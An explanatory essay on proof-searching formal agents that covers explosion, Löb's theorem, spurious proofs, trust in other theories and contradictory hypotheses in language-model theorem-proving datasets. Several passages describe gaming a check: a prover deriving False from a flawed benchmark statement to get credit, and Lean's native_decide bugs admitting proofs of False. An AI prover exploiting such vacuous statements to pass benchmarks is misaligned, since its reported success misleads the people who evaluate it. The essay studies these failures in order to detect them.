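# When a Formal Agent Derives a Contradiction: Whether the Agent Itself Becomes Incoherent

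## Contradictions, explosion and agents that read their own code

A formal agent is a computer program that chooses actions by proving things about their results. It does this by applying fixed rules of inference to a stock of axioms. Logicians and AI researchers study such programs because they can analyze every step of the reasoning mathematically, including the steps that go wrong. If the agent uses classical logic and derives a contradiction, it can then prove any statement. The contradiction's implications for the agent itself are harder to determine, and depend on where the contradiction came from.

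Suppose a program can do some arithmetic and stores reports from its users. One user enters "the tank holds 3 litres" and another "the tank holds 4 litres". The program derives 3 = 4, subtracts 3 from both sides, and prints a proof of 0 = 1. Is the program now broken?

Such cases are ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) gives the example of a large database that picks up inconsistent information through typing errors or because it has several sources, and adds that no general algorithm exists for spotting logical falsehood. The printout alone does not show whether anything is wrong with the program, because its last line would be the same whether the program had added both reports to its axioms or only assumed them to see what would follow. In the first case, the program is committed to 0 = 1 and every other statement. In the second, it has proved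 that at least one report is wrong, in the same way that mathematicians prove a claim by refuting its negation.

### Theories, consistency and soundness

A formal theory is a set of axioms and inference rules, together with everything provable from them. A machine must be able to recognize the axioms and check each use of a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a machine can then decide whether any given finite sequence of formulas is a proof. A program can therefore search for proofs by testing the finite sequences in order of length.

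Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the natural numbers, and it is the agent's theory from here on unless otherwise stated. It has axioms for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. It also has a scheme of induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does.

A contradiction, written ⊥, is a statement together with its negation, or any sentence equivalent to that. In arithmetic, the usual choice is 0 = 1. A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives three versions of this condition: the theory proves no sentence along with its negation, it does not prove ⊥, and there is at least one sentence it does not prove. These are equivalent in classical logic, although the third looks far weaker, for a reason explained in the next few paragraphs.

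A theory is sound if it proves only true statements. Soundness implies consistency, because a contradiction is not true, but a consistent theory can still be unsound. For example, a database whose only entry is "the door is locked" is consistent, but it is unsound if the door is open. The difference matters to anyone inspecting an agent. The agent's own reasoning can expose an inconsistency by producing a proof of ⊥, but it may never expose unsoundness, however long the agent reasons. Detecting unsoundness may require checking the agent's claims against the world.

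These words apply to theories, whereas "incoherent" applies to agents. An agent is incoherent when its beliefs or choices fail some standard of rationality, so whoever uses the word has to say which standard. One standard is that the agent proves no contradiction. Another is that it never takes an option it has shown to be worse, and an agent can meet either standard while failing the other.

### Why everything follows from a contradiction

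Explosion is the rule that every statement follows from a contradiction. Its four-line proof works for any statements P and Q.

1. P (premise)
2. not-P (premise)
3. P or Q (from line 1)
4. Q (from lines 2 and 3)

William of Soissons discovered this argument in the twelfth century. Line 3 uses *disjunction introduction*, the rule that "P or Q" follows from P, whatever Q is. Line 4 uses *disjunctive syllogism*, the rule that Q follows from "P or Q" and "not P". Each rule is hard to object to on its own, but a logic without explosion has to give up one of them or forbid chaining them together.

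Suppose an agent takes Q to be "action a pays a million". The four lines prove Q, but they can also prove "action a pays nothing", and the same pair of statements for every other action. The theory therefore proves every ranking of the options as well as its reverse, so what the agent does depends on which proof it finds first.

If the contradiction is 0 = 1, an agent that calculates with payoffs does not need the two rules. Multiplying both sides by n gives 0 = n for every n, so the agent can prove that all numbers, and therefore all payoffs, are equal. Changing the logic of "or" would not block this proof, which uses only multiplication and the substitution of equals for equals.

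### Conditionals with false antecedents

In classical logic, "if A then B" is the material conditional, which is false only when A is true and B is false. It is therefore equivalent to "not-A or B", and it is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. For example, "if 7 is even, the tank is full" and "if 7 is even, the tank is empty" are both true. A program that has proved not-A can derive the conditional in one step, by disjunction introduction.

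Explosion is separate from the rule that a conditional with a false antecedent is true, though people confuse the two because in both cases anything seems to follow from something false. Explosion derives any statement Q from two premises, P and not-P. The rule for conditionals needs only one premise, not-A, and no contradiction, but it yields only "if A then B". To get from there to B, the program would also need A, which a consistent theory that proves not-A does not prove. Such a theory therefore contains any number of these conditionals without every statement becoming a theorem. In the three-valued logic LP, whose truth tables the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a conditional with a simply false antecedent is still true although explosion fails.

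Removing explosion from an agent's logic therefore does nothing about empty conditionals, which the agent encounters when it reasons about an option it will not take.

### How a program can contain its own text

To reason about itself, an agent needs its own program as data. At first sight this looks impossible. A program that contained a complete copy of its text would have to contain, inside that copy, another copy, and so on without end. The way out is to store a template in place of a copy and let the program fill the template in. Two lines of Python are enough:

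```
s = 's = %r\nsource = s %% s'
source = s % s
```

The string s is the text of the program with a gap, marked %r, where the string itself should go. (The \n is a line break, and %% produces a single percent sign.) The second line of the program fills the gap with a quoted copy of s, so the variable `source` then holds both lines of the program, character for character. This avoids an infinite regress because s contains the gap instead of a copy of itself.

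Programmers call such a program a quine. The trick works for an agent of any length, since the designer can put the rest of the agent's code into the template too. Two programs can also hold each other's text this way. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses quining for a pair of programs, an agent and the world around it, that refer to each other.

Arithmetic has a counterpart. Gödel showed how to code formulas and proofs as numbers, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers, and the same can be done for programs and their runs. "A returns 10" is then a sentence of arithmetic. If A does return 10, PA proves that sentence, by following the computation step by step to its end. The part of the quine falls to the *diagonal lemma*. For any formula F(x) there is a mechanical recipe for a sentence D such that PA proves

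D ↔ F(code of D).

Textbooks often gloss D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on this gloss, because the lemma guarantees that the two sides have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. The proofs below need only the equivalence.

### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

Write □P for the arithmetical statement that the theory proves P, or more exactly that some number codes a proof of P. This is a different statement from P. If P is about a tank, □P is still about numbers. Three facts about □ do all the work, and *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* lists them as the Hilbert-Bernays-Löb conditions:

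- If PA proves P, then PA proves □P. Checking a given proof is a finite computation, and PA can follow it.
- PA proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q. One puts the two proofs end to end and adds a line.
- PA proves □P → □□P. This is the first fact over again, now established inside PA, and a full proof of it takes about a dozen tedious pages.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. For PA, the unprovable sentence is ¬□⊥. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G that is provably equivalent to ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G by the first fact and ¬□G by the equivalence, so a consistent PA does not prove G. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If PA also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and therefore G, which would make it inconsistent.

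An agent's failure to prove its own theory consistent is therefore not a sign of a fault, but success would be. By explosion, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language, including the one that asserts its consistency. Adding ¬□⊥ to PA as a new axiom does not help. The resulting theory is stronger, and sound if PA is sound, but it cannot prove its own consistency either.

Adding the opposite axiom, □⊥ ("PA proves a contradiction"), to Peano arithmetic gives a stranger theory, PA⁺, which appears in the textbook as an exercise. If PA is consistent, so is PA⁺. Otherwise PA would refute □⊥ and so prove its own consistency, which a consistent PA cannot do. The axiom is false, so PA⁺ is consistent but unsound. PA⁺ also proves "PA⁺ is inconsistent", because it proves everything PA proves. An agent that ran on PA⁺ would print a theorem about its own inconsistency but would never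 print 0 = 1. It would have a false belief about numbers. Anyone who took the printed theorem for an actual contradiction would be confusing □⊥ with ⊥.

Löb's theorem concerns trust in one's own proofs. If a theory proves "if P is provable, then P", in symbols □P → P, then it proves P. The proof follows the pattern of a well-known paradox. Consider the sentence "if this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists". Assume that it is true; then what it states holds, and with its antecedent granted, Santa Claus exists. That reasoning has just established the conditional, so the sentence is true, so Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument puts "provable" in place of "true", and then nothing paradoxical remains:

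1. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S that is provably equivalent to □S → P.
2. Suppose S has a proof. Then the theory proves □S → P, and it also proves □S, so it proves P. The theory can retrace this reasoning, which gives it □S → □P.
3. By hypothesis it proves □P → P. Chaining the two gives □S → P.
4. But that is equivalent to S, so the theory has proved S. It therefore proves □S, and from line 3 it gets P.

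Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is ⊥. The consistency statement ¬□⊥ is the same as □⊥ → ⊥, so a theory that proved its own consistency would also prove ⊥.

The *reflection principle* is the assumption that whatever a given theory proves is true, written □P → P for every P. It is correct for a sound theory, but Löb's theorem shows that a consistent theory proves □P → P about itself only where it already proves P, so the instances it can prove are of no use. The wiki page *Löb's theorem and computer programs* illustrates this with a short program, ProofSeeker(X), which tries 1, 2, 3 and so on as possible codes of a proof of X and halts when it finds one. PA proves "If ProofSeeker(X) halts, then X is true" for exactly those X on which ProofSeeker does halt. An agent built on PA therefore cannot prove, as a general rule, that an action is safe whenever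 it can prove the action safe.

PA proves a version of the theorem about itself, □(□P → P) → □P, and writers on agents usually quote this version.

### An agent that searches for proofs

The basic agent comes from a forum post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, which was circulating by August 2010. A follow-up, *Controlling Constant Programs*, credits the model to Vladimir Slepnev. The model consists of two programs, a world U and an agent A. U calls A and returns a payoff. The world below is a small example that Demski and Garrabrant use, in which the agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and only the money matters.

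```
def U():                              # the world: returns a payoff
    if A() == 5:  return 5
    if A() == 10: return 10

def A():                              # the agent: holds the text of A and U
    action, best = 5, -1              # default if the search finds nothing
    for proof in PA_proofs(max_length = N):
        if proof ends in "A() = a → U() = u" and u > best:
            action, best = a, u
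    return action
```

Here a is 5 or 10, and u is any whole number. A never runs U, because U would call A again and the two would loop for ever. It only looks for proofs about the text of the two programs. A is an embedded agent, meaning it is part of the world it reasons about, so its own program is among the facts it can study.

Neither program takes any input, so their text alone determines their outputs, and one of the two sentences "A() = 5" and "A() = 10" is mathematically false. The agent does not know in advance which one. PA can refute the false sentence with a proof that traces A's run to the end, and so PA can also derive 0 = 1 from that sentence. This contradiction refutes the assumption that A takes the other bill, but it does not make PA inconsistent or the agent incoherent.

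"A() = 10 → U() = 10" has a short proof, because if A returns 10, the second line of U makes U return 10. The proof of "A() = 5 → U() = 5" is just as short, and neither proof depends on A's code. If N is large enough for the search to reach both proofs, A returns 10, unless it also finds a proof of some higher payoff.

An empty conditional could in principle lead A to take the five. Since A returns 10, "A() = 5" is false, which makes "A() = 5 → U() = 1,000,000" true, and PA proves it. If A found that proof, it would take the five. But then "A() = 5" would be true, and PA would prove it by following the run. PA would then prove U() = 1,000,000 from the conditional and U() = 5 from U's source code, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, every proof of that conditional is longer than N. The obvious proof is too long because it has to follow A through its whole search, which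 covers every proof up to length N.

The argument guarantees only the winning conditional, because A makes its antecedent true by acting on it. A commenter on the original post pointed out that the argument does not guarantee the conditional about the action A passes over. That conditional is a true theorem of PA, but the argument does not show that A would have received the stated payoff if it had acted differently. The guarantee also depends on A choosing the highest payoff found in the whole search. Demski and Garrabrant describe a slightly different agent that takes the five as soon as it finds a proof that taking the five pays more than taking the ten. With enough time to search, it finds such a proof. This *spurious proof* is valid only because the agent does not take the ten.

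## Working out whose contradiction it is

An agent that takes the five because of a spurious proof chooses badly without having proved anything false. An agent can also derive 0 = 1 when nothing is wrong with the agent itself. A commenter on a decision theory forum gave an example. Suppose that a world program W contains a function f, that W provably never calls f with the argument 1, and that f is a rational agent that knows W's source code. Running f on 1 would still return a definite value, unless the run never ended. At worst, the commenter argued, f "deduces" a contradiction and "goes insane", which is different from the agent itself being in an inconsistent state.

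### An input that never arrives

In the version below, W makes one call, with the argument 0. The switch ASSUME_CALL controls whether f adds a premise about where its input came from.

```
def W():                          # the world: one call, with argument 0
    return f(0)

def f(x):                         # the agent: holds the text of W and f
    premises = AXIOMS_OF_PA
    if ASSUME_CALL:
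        premises = premises + ["W calls f(" + str(x) + ")"]
    for proof in proofs(premises, max_length = N):
        if proof ends in "0 = 1":
            return -1             # an alarm value
    return 2 * x + 5
```

With the switch off, f searches PA alone. If PA is consistent, f finds no proof of 0 = 1 and reaches its last line, so f(0) = 5 and f(1) = 7. W never uses the 7, but anyone can get it by running f on 1 outside W.

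With the switch on, f(0) is still 5, because "W calls f(0)" is true and PA proves it. When the argument is 1, f adds the premise "W calls f(1)". This conflicts with a theorem, since PA proves from W's text that W calls f only with 0. If N is large enough, the search derives 0 = 1, so f(1) = −1.

The contradiction therefore depends on the sentence that f added about its own situation. W, PA and the number 1 do not produce a contradiction by themselves. In both versions, f(1) has a definite value, 7 in one and −1 in the other.

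This f clearly signals a contradiction because its code tests for 0 = 1. An f that picked actions by proven payoff would have no such test, and after a contradiction it could prove any payoff for any action, by explosion. That is presumably what the commenter meant by insanity. What f does after deriving a contradiction can matter in practice, because in some worlds f's value at an input helps determine whether f receives that input. In a hitchhiking example from the comments on *Controlling Constant Programs*, the driver picks up only a traveller whose f would pay after being picked up.

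The commenter also offered an analogy from mechanics. The Lagrangian L of a moving body is its kinetic energy less its potential energy, as a function of the position q and the velocity q̇. MIT's *The Principle of Least Action* gives the equation that the body's actual path satisfies:

∂L/∂q − d/dt (∂L/∂q̇) = 0.

Here ∂L/∂q is the rate at which L changes when q changes and q̇ stays fixed. We can take this derivative because L has a value for every pair of numbers, including pairs that the body never takes on. It doesn't matter that velocity is the rate of change of position, so the two can't vary independently along a path. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, L = ½mq̇² − ½kq². The two partial derivatives are −kq and mq̇, and the equation becomes mq̈ = −kq, which is the correct law of motion. Similarly, f has a value for arguments that W never supplies.

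The analogy covers only half of the remark. L is a formula and contains no information about the path, whereas f contains W's text and can compare its input with that text. In f, the contradiction comes from adding a premise like "the body is now at this q with this q̇", and nothing in mechanics corresponds to that step.

### Five cases

Let T be the agent's theory. T ⊢ P means that T proves P, and T + A is T with the sentence A as an extra axiom. When two theories are involved, a subscript on the box names the theory, so □ₛP is the arithmetical statement that S proves P.

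| What has happened | In symbols | Example | Test | Verdict on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An assumption fails | T + A ⊢ ⊥, so T ⊢ ¬A | Assuming that program B outputs 1 leads to 0 = 1 | Remove A and check the proof again; it should fail | Nothing wrong; the agent has learned ¬A |
| 2. Another theory is inconsistent | T ⊢ □ₛ⊥ | The agent checks another program's proof of 0 = 1 | See whether T treats S's theorems as true | Unharmed, unless T trusts S |
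| 3. T proves its own inconsistency | T ⊢ □ₜ⊥ | PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" | Demand the proof of ⊥ itself; there may be none | Possibly consistent, certainly unsound |
| 4. T is inconsistent, and the agent has the proof | T ⊢ ⊥ | Both tank reports are axioms, and the program prints 0 = 1 | Check that the proof uses axioms only | Incoherent, by the standard that an agent proves no contradiction |
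| 5. Stored beliefs conflict, unnoticed | The beliefs entail ⊥; no run has derived it | Both tank reports sit in storage and no run has compared them | Search for ⊥ from the stored beliefs alone | Inconsistent beliefs, but no bad inference yet |

All five cases can leave a line containing ⊥ in an agent's records or in the output of whoever inspects the agent. The reader has to work out which case it is from the surrounding lines.

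### When an assumption fails

Suppose an agent wants to know whether the following program outputs 1.

```
def B():
    n = 0
    for i in range(10**12):
        n = n + 2
    return n
```

Running B would take a trillion additions. A proof by contradiction is much shorter:

1. B() = 1 (assumption)
2. n is even after every pass through the loop (from B's source, by induction: 0 is even, and adding 2 keeps it even)
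3. B() is even (from line 2)
4. 1 is even (from lines 1 and 3)
5. ⊥ (from line 4, since PA proves that 1 is odd)
6. B() ≠ 1 (from lines 1 to 5, dropping the assumption)

Line 5 is a contradiction in T + "B() = 1". Line 6 no longer depends on the assumption, so it is a theorem of T. If an inspector deletes line 1 and rechecks the proof, line 4 fails, which confirms that the contradiction depended on the assumption.

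Such contradictions also arise when an agent reasons about its own options. *Controlling Constant Programs* considers an agent that has proved two conflicting conditionals, that if it takes action 2 it gets 1,000 and that if it takes action 2 it gets 2,000. As a reader pointed out in the comments, together these refute only "the agent takes action 2", so they don't make the theory inconsistent. The reply agreed, but added that the agent could then prove every payoff for action 2, which breaks an agent that chooses by proven payoff. The fault is in how the program uses conditionals about an action the agent doesn't take, not in the theory.

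Deriving ⊥ from T + A counts against A only if T is consistent on its own. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) makes this condition explicit for a program that checks proofs of results in Euclid's *Elements* and refutes a faulty step by deriving a contradiction from it. The argument that this method works starts from the assumption that the geometrical axioms and the hypotheses of the problem do not already prove False. If they did, the method would refute correct steps as readily as faulty ones.

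A programming error can turn a harmless refutation into an inconsistent theory. Suppose the agent saves line 4, "1 is even", to its list of established results without recording that the line depends on the assumption in line 1. The next search that uses the list can derive ⊥ from no assumptions. An agent that stores intermediate results should therefore store each one with the assumptions it depends on.

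### How trust spreads another theory's contradiction

Suppose a second program has both tank reports among its axioms, and let S be its theory. S proves 0 = 1. The first agent can check that proof, so T ⊢ □ₛ⊥. T also proves □ₛP for every sentence P of S's language, because S can derive any sentence from a contradiction. None of these theorems is a contradiction in T, because each is about what S proves.

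Now let T accept the reflection principle for S, so that □ₛP → P is an axiom for every P. Three lines are enough:

1. □ₛ⊥ (T has checked S's proof)
2. □ₛ⊥ → ⊥ (reflection, with ⊥ as P)
3. ⊥ (from lines 1 and 2)

T is now as inconsistent as S because the agent treated S's theorems as true. It did not need to copy any of S's axioms.

Checking that S is consistent does not make this trust safe. Suppose the agent's theory is PA and the advisor is PA⁺, which is PA with the false axiom □⊥ added. PA⁺ is consistent if PA is. Suppose also that the agent accepts □⁺P → P for every P, where □⁺P means "PA⁺ proves P".

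1. □⁺(□⊥) (□⊥ is an axiom of PA⁺, and PA can verify that)
2. □⊥ (from line 1, by reflection)
3. □⁺⊥ (from line 2, since every proof in PA is also a proof in PA⁺)
4. ⊥ (from line 3, by reflection)

So trusting an advisor that never proves a contradiction can still lead an agent to prove one. But if S and T are both sound, all the new axioms are true, and T stays consistent.

Narrowing T's trust in S helps less than one might hope. If T believes S only about the level in the tank, an inconsistent S still proves both "3 litres" and "4 litres", and T still reaches ⊥. If T instead believes S only when S proves a sentence of the form "action a is safe", T may well remain consistent, because no two such sentences contradict each other, but it now proves that every action is safe. For someone relying on the agent, this could be worse than a contradiction, since no proof of 0 = 1 will ever reveal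 the fault.

Proof software has had this problem in practice. People and language models write formal proofs in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core, the kernel, checks every step. Lean's `native_decide` command settles some statements by compiling and running a program, and the kernel accepts the result through a special axiom that works much like a reflection principle for the compiler. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) warn in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that known bugs in the compiled code have led to proofs of False. They recommend that anyone scoring automated provers disallow the command or restrict it carefully.

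### A theorem about one's own inconsistency

An inspector who finds that an agent's theory T proves □ₜ⊥, as PA⁺ proves □⁺⊥, can firmly conclude one thing, that T is unsound. If T is consistent, □ₜ⊥ is false, so T has proved a falsehood. If T is inconsistent, it proves 0 = 1, which is also false.

To find out which of the two it is, the inspector can ask for an actual proof of ⊥, since □ₜ⊥ means that one exists. A theory has such a proof exactly when it is inconsistent, and a checker can verify the proof. PA⁺ is consistent, so for any given number n, a finite computation shows that n does not code a proof of ⊥ in PA⁺, and PA⁺ proves this result. PA⁺ therefore proves that some number codes such a proof, and also proves, for each particular number, that it does not. Logicians call such a theory *omega-inconsistent*. No contradiction follows, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely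 many of these refutations.

Asking for a proof of a contradiction can show that T is inconsistent, but not that it is consistent. A search that has found nothing after a year might succeed the next day, and T cannot remove the doubt by proving its own consistency.

Whether the false theorem does harm depends on which theorems the agent's code acts on. T proves □ₜ⊥, and PA proves that if T proves a contradiction, T proves everything, so T also proves □ₜP for every P. An agent that acts when it has proved "action a is safe" is unaffected by these theorems, because they do not yield P. An agent that acts when it has proved "T proves that action a is safe" will approve every action. In a sound theory, the two designs approve the same actions.

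### Conflicts that the program has not derived

A theory with conflicting axioms is inconsistent whether or not anyone has found the proof. A program, by contrast, has only its stored sentences and whatever it has derived from them so far. If it holds "every tank in the yard is full", "tank 7 is in the yard" and "tank 7 is empty", its beliefs are inconsistent, but it may answer questions about the other tanks for years without combining the three.

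Believing "A" and "A implies B" does not compel anyone to believe "B", and adding the belief that "A" and "A implies B" together imply "B" does not help. Lewis Carroll made this point in his dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise, and AlephNeil summarizes it in *All of AlephNeil's Comments + Replies*, a collection of the forum member's posts. Someone still has to draw the inference, which is an event in a program's run and not part of any list of sentences, however complete.

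An agent whose stored beliefs cannot all be true together, but which has not yet derived a contradiction, is already incoherent if coherence requires its beliefs to be jointly possible. It still counts as coherent if the standard is only that it derive no contradiction, and it may continue to meet that standard if its searches are short or stay within one subject. The damage starts when the program derives ⊥ and keeps using it as a premise, and its severity depends on how the agent handles inconsistent beliefs.

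How hard it is to find the conflict depends on the language the beliefs are written in. If they use only "and", "or" and "not" over finitely many basic statements, a program can check them completely by trying every assignment of true and false, though this may take an enormous amount of time. If they also use quantifiers and arithmetic, a search can confirm that a conflict exists, but no algorithm can confirm in every case that there is none.

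### Provers that look for contradictory hypotheses

This problem is common in automated theorem proving, because much of the provers' training material consists of formal statements that language models translated from ordinary mathematics. A bad translation can have hypotheses that contradict each other. The theorem is then *vacuous*, meaning it can be proved by explosion whatever its conclusion.

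Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, describe an early filter for contradictory hypotheses. They collected 869,659 competition problems in natural language and had their model translate them into Lean. The model also tried to prove each statement with its conclusion replaced by False. If it found a proof, the hypotheses were contradictory and the developers discarded the statement. One of the model's translations assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1. Setting z = 1 gives 1 = −1, and the refutation took one line of Lean. This filter and a separate quality score left 712,073 statements.

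The prover refuted an assumption. It derived False from the hypotheses in Lean, so the hypotheses cannot all hold, but this does not affect Lean's own consistency. For the person who maintains the collection, the same proof reveals a conflict in the stored material that nobody had noticed.

Xin and colleagues used a second technique that depends on the first. At least 20% of the statements were wrong even after filtering, so the prover searched for a proof of each statement and a proof of its negation in parallel, and stopped when it found either one. They justified this by saying that a proof of either one shows the other to be unprovable. That is correct only if the hypotheses are consistent. If they are contradictory, both proofs exist, and a search that stops at the first will not reveal the contradiction.

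*Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains a language model to work with Z3, a solver that tries to determine whether a set of formulas can be true together. On a puzzle with twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people, the model found that the premises were incompatible with the hypothesis and also with its negation. In classical logic one of the two must hold, so the premises themselves had to be inconsistent, and the model confirmed this by submitting them to Z3 alone. It also found the premises inconsistent in a puzzle about rabbits, squirrels and turtles, but still failed to see that the expected answer there was "Uncertain".

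Other recent systems describe contradictions less exactly. *Ax-Prover* (2025) reports on an agent that met a badly translated problem about four prime numbers. The agent declared the premises contradictory, on the grounds that a certain sum must be 17, not 190, and proved a negation instead. The paper concludes that the original theorem was not provable. But if the premises had contradicted each other, the original would have been provable by explosion. The agent's altered theorem has the sum of 190 in its conclusion, so the premises seem to have contradicted the goal rather than each other. In that case, the premises were consistent and the goal was false.

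*On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that inspects unfinished proofs. The instructions describe goals with contradictory hypotheses as "vacuously true but practically unprovable" and give an example with the hypotheses n = 0 and n = 1 and the goal n + 1 = 2. But this goal follows directly from n = 1, and any goal follows from the two hypotheses together. The instructions also describe such a state as impossible to reach in a valid proof. However, a proof by cases often reaches one when a case conflicts with something already known, and the proof closes that case by pointing out the conflict. A prover that avoided every contradiction would lose this ordinary way to finish a proof.

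An easier check works on proofs that already exist. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes an ongoing project to translate the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work from the US standards institute NIST, into Lean. The project's checker replaces the conclusion of a proved theorem with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, and the most likely explanation is that the hypotheses are contradictory. Every consistent theory has at least one sentence it cannot prove, and the placeholder serves as that sentence.

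Mei and Douglas introduced the check after a language model approved their flawed version of an entry on the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. A later review of the proof found that two hypotheses, one about completeness and one about ordering, could not both hold. The check examines only the proof, so it will miss contradictory hypotheses if the prover happened to find a proof that does not use the contradiction. Trying to prove False directly, as DeepSeek-Prover did, avoids this gap, but it requires a new search for every statement and can run out of time.

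Published test sets contain such errors too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, some of which recur across versions. They found 398 issues with a machine-checkable certificate, including false theorems and unsound axioms as well as unsatisfiable hypotheses. In one combinatorics problem, the translator tried to say that a number was the smallest period of a sequence, but wrote a condition that Lean's simplifier immediately refutes. A prover could derive False from that condition, prove the goal by explosion, and get credit for solving the problem.

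*The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper, describes the most aggressive search for a hidden conflict. Its Lean codebase initially took several results from the literature as unproved inputs. If one of these were false as written, the main theorems would hold vacuously. The researchers therefore gave an agent running OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra several hours to prove something they believed to be out of reach, or else to find a counterexample to one of the inputs. The agent did not find that proof, but it found wrong claims in two of the sources. According to the paper, deriving a formal contradiction from them in Lean would still not have been easy. No run had produced ⊥ even though the inputs were false, so a search for ⊥ alone would probably have missed the errors. The researchers then proved the inputs in Lean one by one, which removes the need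 to trust them.

### Is an agent anything more than its theory?

The five cases assume that one can talk about an agent and its theory separately. Someone might object that if an agent reasons only by proof, its beliefs are the theorems of T and its choices follow from those theorems. The word "agent" would then have nothing else to refer to, and an inconsistency in T would be an inconsistency in the agent. If so, the distinction in the forum remark would not exist.

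Suppose the proof-searching agent A, which chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, searches for proofs in the theory PA + "0 = 1". This theory proves "A() = 5", "A() = 10" and "A() = 7". But A's search is finite, its variable `action` never holds two values at once, and it returns one value. Anyone can trace the run, and PA without the added axiom proves what the result is.

One theory can also drive different agents. If A were changed to stop and return a default action when it meets a proof of 0 = 1, the same theorems would be available to it, but it might behave entirely differently. The set of sentences that a program prints also need not be a theory. A program could print the theorems of PA one after another, with the single extra line "PA is consistent" somewhere among them. Most of what follows from that line would never appear, so the output would not be closed under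 inference. Treating this program as a formal theory adds an interpretation that its code does not supply.

The objection holds for an idealized agent that believes every consequence of its beliefs at once. Such an agent cannot have an unnoticed conflict, so case 5 reduces to case 4. Some models of rational belief assume this kind of agent, but no program that derives its conclusions one step at a time can be one.

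The reply is also limited, because a definite output does not show that a program is coherent. Even a badly broken program has one if it halts. Read literally, the claim that f is not in an inconsistent state is true of any computer, whatever it has proved. The claim is informative only when we ask which premises a run used and what the program keeps afterwards. In the example, f adds "W calls f(1)" for one run and then discards it, so f(0) is still 5 after f(1) has returned −1. If f added that sentence to its permanent axioms, the next run on 0 would derive the same contradiction, and W would receive −1 instead of 5.

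## Responding to an input the agent can prove it will never receive

W never calls f with the argument 1, so W's payoff does not depend on f(1). In other worlds, the payoff depends entirely on how a program would respond to an input that never arrives. Forum writers discuss a very simple case, the *extremely counterfactual mugging*, in which a predictor called Omega knows how the agent makes decisions. If Omega predicts that the agent would pay $100 when asked, Omega gives it $1,000 and does not ask. If Omega predicts that the agent would refuse, Omega asks for the $100.

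Suppose that Omega is never wrong. An agent that would pay receives $1,000. An agent that would refuse receives the request, refuses, and ends up with nothing. Nobody ever hands over $100, because these four statements cannot all be true:

- Omega asks only agents that it predicts would refuse.
- Omega's predictions are always right.
- Omega is asking this agent for $100.
- This agent pays when asked.

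One reader of the puzzle argued that there is nothing to decide, because Omega has predicted a refusal and is right by definition, so the agent will refuse. That reasoning is consistent, but it costs the agent $1,000, because Omega asks exactly the agents that reason this way. An agent that would pay if asked can prove that it will never receive the request.

The name comes from an older puzzle, *Counterfactual Mugging*, in which Omega tosses a coin. On one side Omega asks the agent for $100, and on the other it pays the agent a large sum if it predicts that the agent would have paid. An agent with a policy of paying loses $100 whenever Omega asks. The extreme version has no coin, and the same policy loses no money in any run that can occur.

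### What "would pay if asked" means

A participant in the forum discussion showed that the rules, read literally, let a refuser collect the award. Suppose the agent is certain to refuse, and Omega has an additional rule to award $1,000 no matter what. Omega can then prove that it will never ask. The statement "If I ask, the agent pays" is a material conditional with a false antecedent, so it is true. Omega therefore predicts payment and awards the money, as the rules require.

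The puzzle's author presumably meant the value that the agent's program returns on the input "asked". That value is a fact about the program, just as f(1) = 7 is a fact about f, and Omega's additional rule cannot change it.

*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* develops this reading for the hitchhiking example, with a driver who is never wrong about which travellers will pay on reaching town. This driver would never take a non-paying traveller to town, so asking what that traveller would do there assumes a contradiction, and any answer follows by explosion. The essay instead encodes the observations a paying traveller would make in town as a number and gives it to the non-paying traveller's program. The program can process this input even though the traveller cannot coherently be in the situation it represents. It returns "don't pay", which the driver uses as the prediction.

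### Taking the request at face value

Suppose the agent treats the request as a true report and adds "Omega is asking me" to its axioms, as f does when its switch is on. Omega's rules and perfect accuracy then imply "I refuse". Since this contradicts "I pay", the agent can prove "if I pay, I get u" for any u.

The agent from the five-and-ten example, which takes the action with the best proven payoff, would quickly find a proof that paying brings some enormous sum. It would pay, and Omega, having predicted this, would award it $1,000. A more cautious agent, which rejects any action with a proven loss, would find an equally short proof that paying costs a million. It would refuse and get nothing. Neither proof depends on how Omega awards money, so the first agent gets the $1,000 by luck. If it also proves that it pays, its axioms are inconsistent and it can prove any payoff for refusing too.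 This response fails because it gives up none of the four statements.

Another response is to conclude that Omega has made a mistake, which gives up the claim that its predictions are always right. Let p be the probability that Omega predicts correctly, and assume it is the same for payers and refusers. A payer receives $1,000 if Omega is right and loses $100 if Omega is wrong. A refuser gets nothing if Omega is right and $1,000 if Omega is wrong. The expected payoffs are

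paying: 1000p − 100(1 − p) = 1100p − 100

refusing: 1000(1 − p) = 1000 − 1000p.

Paying is better when 2100p > 1100, or when p is above 11/21 (about 0.524), so Omega only has to predict slightly better than a coin toss. At p = 0.8, paying is worth $780 and refusing is worth $200.

For any p below 1, the request no longer contradicts paying. A paying agent that hears the request can conclude that Omega has made an error, and explosion does not occur. The agent should also trust Omega a little less afterwards, since it has just seen a prediction fail.

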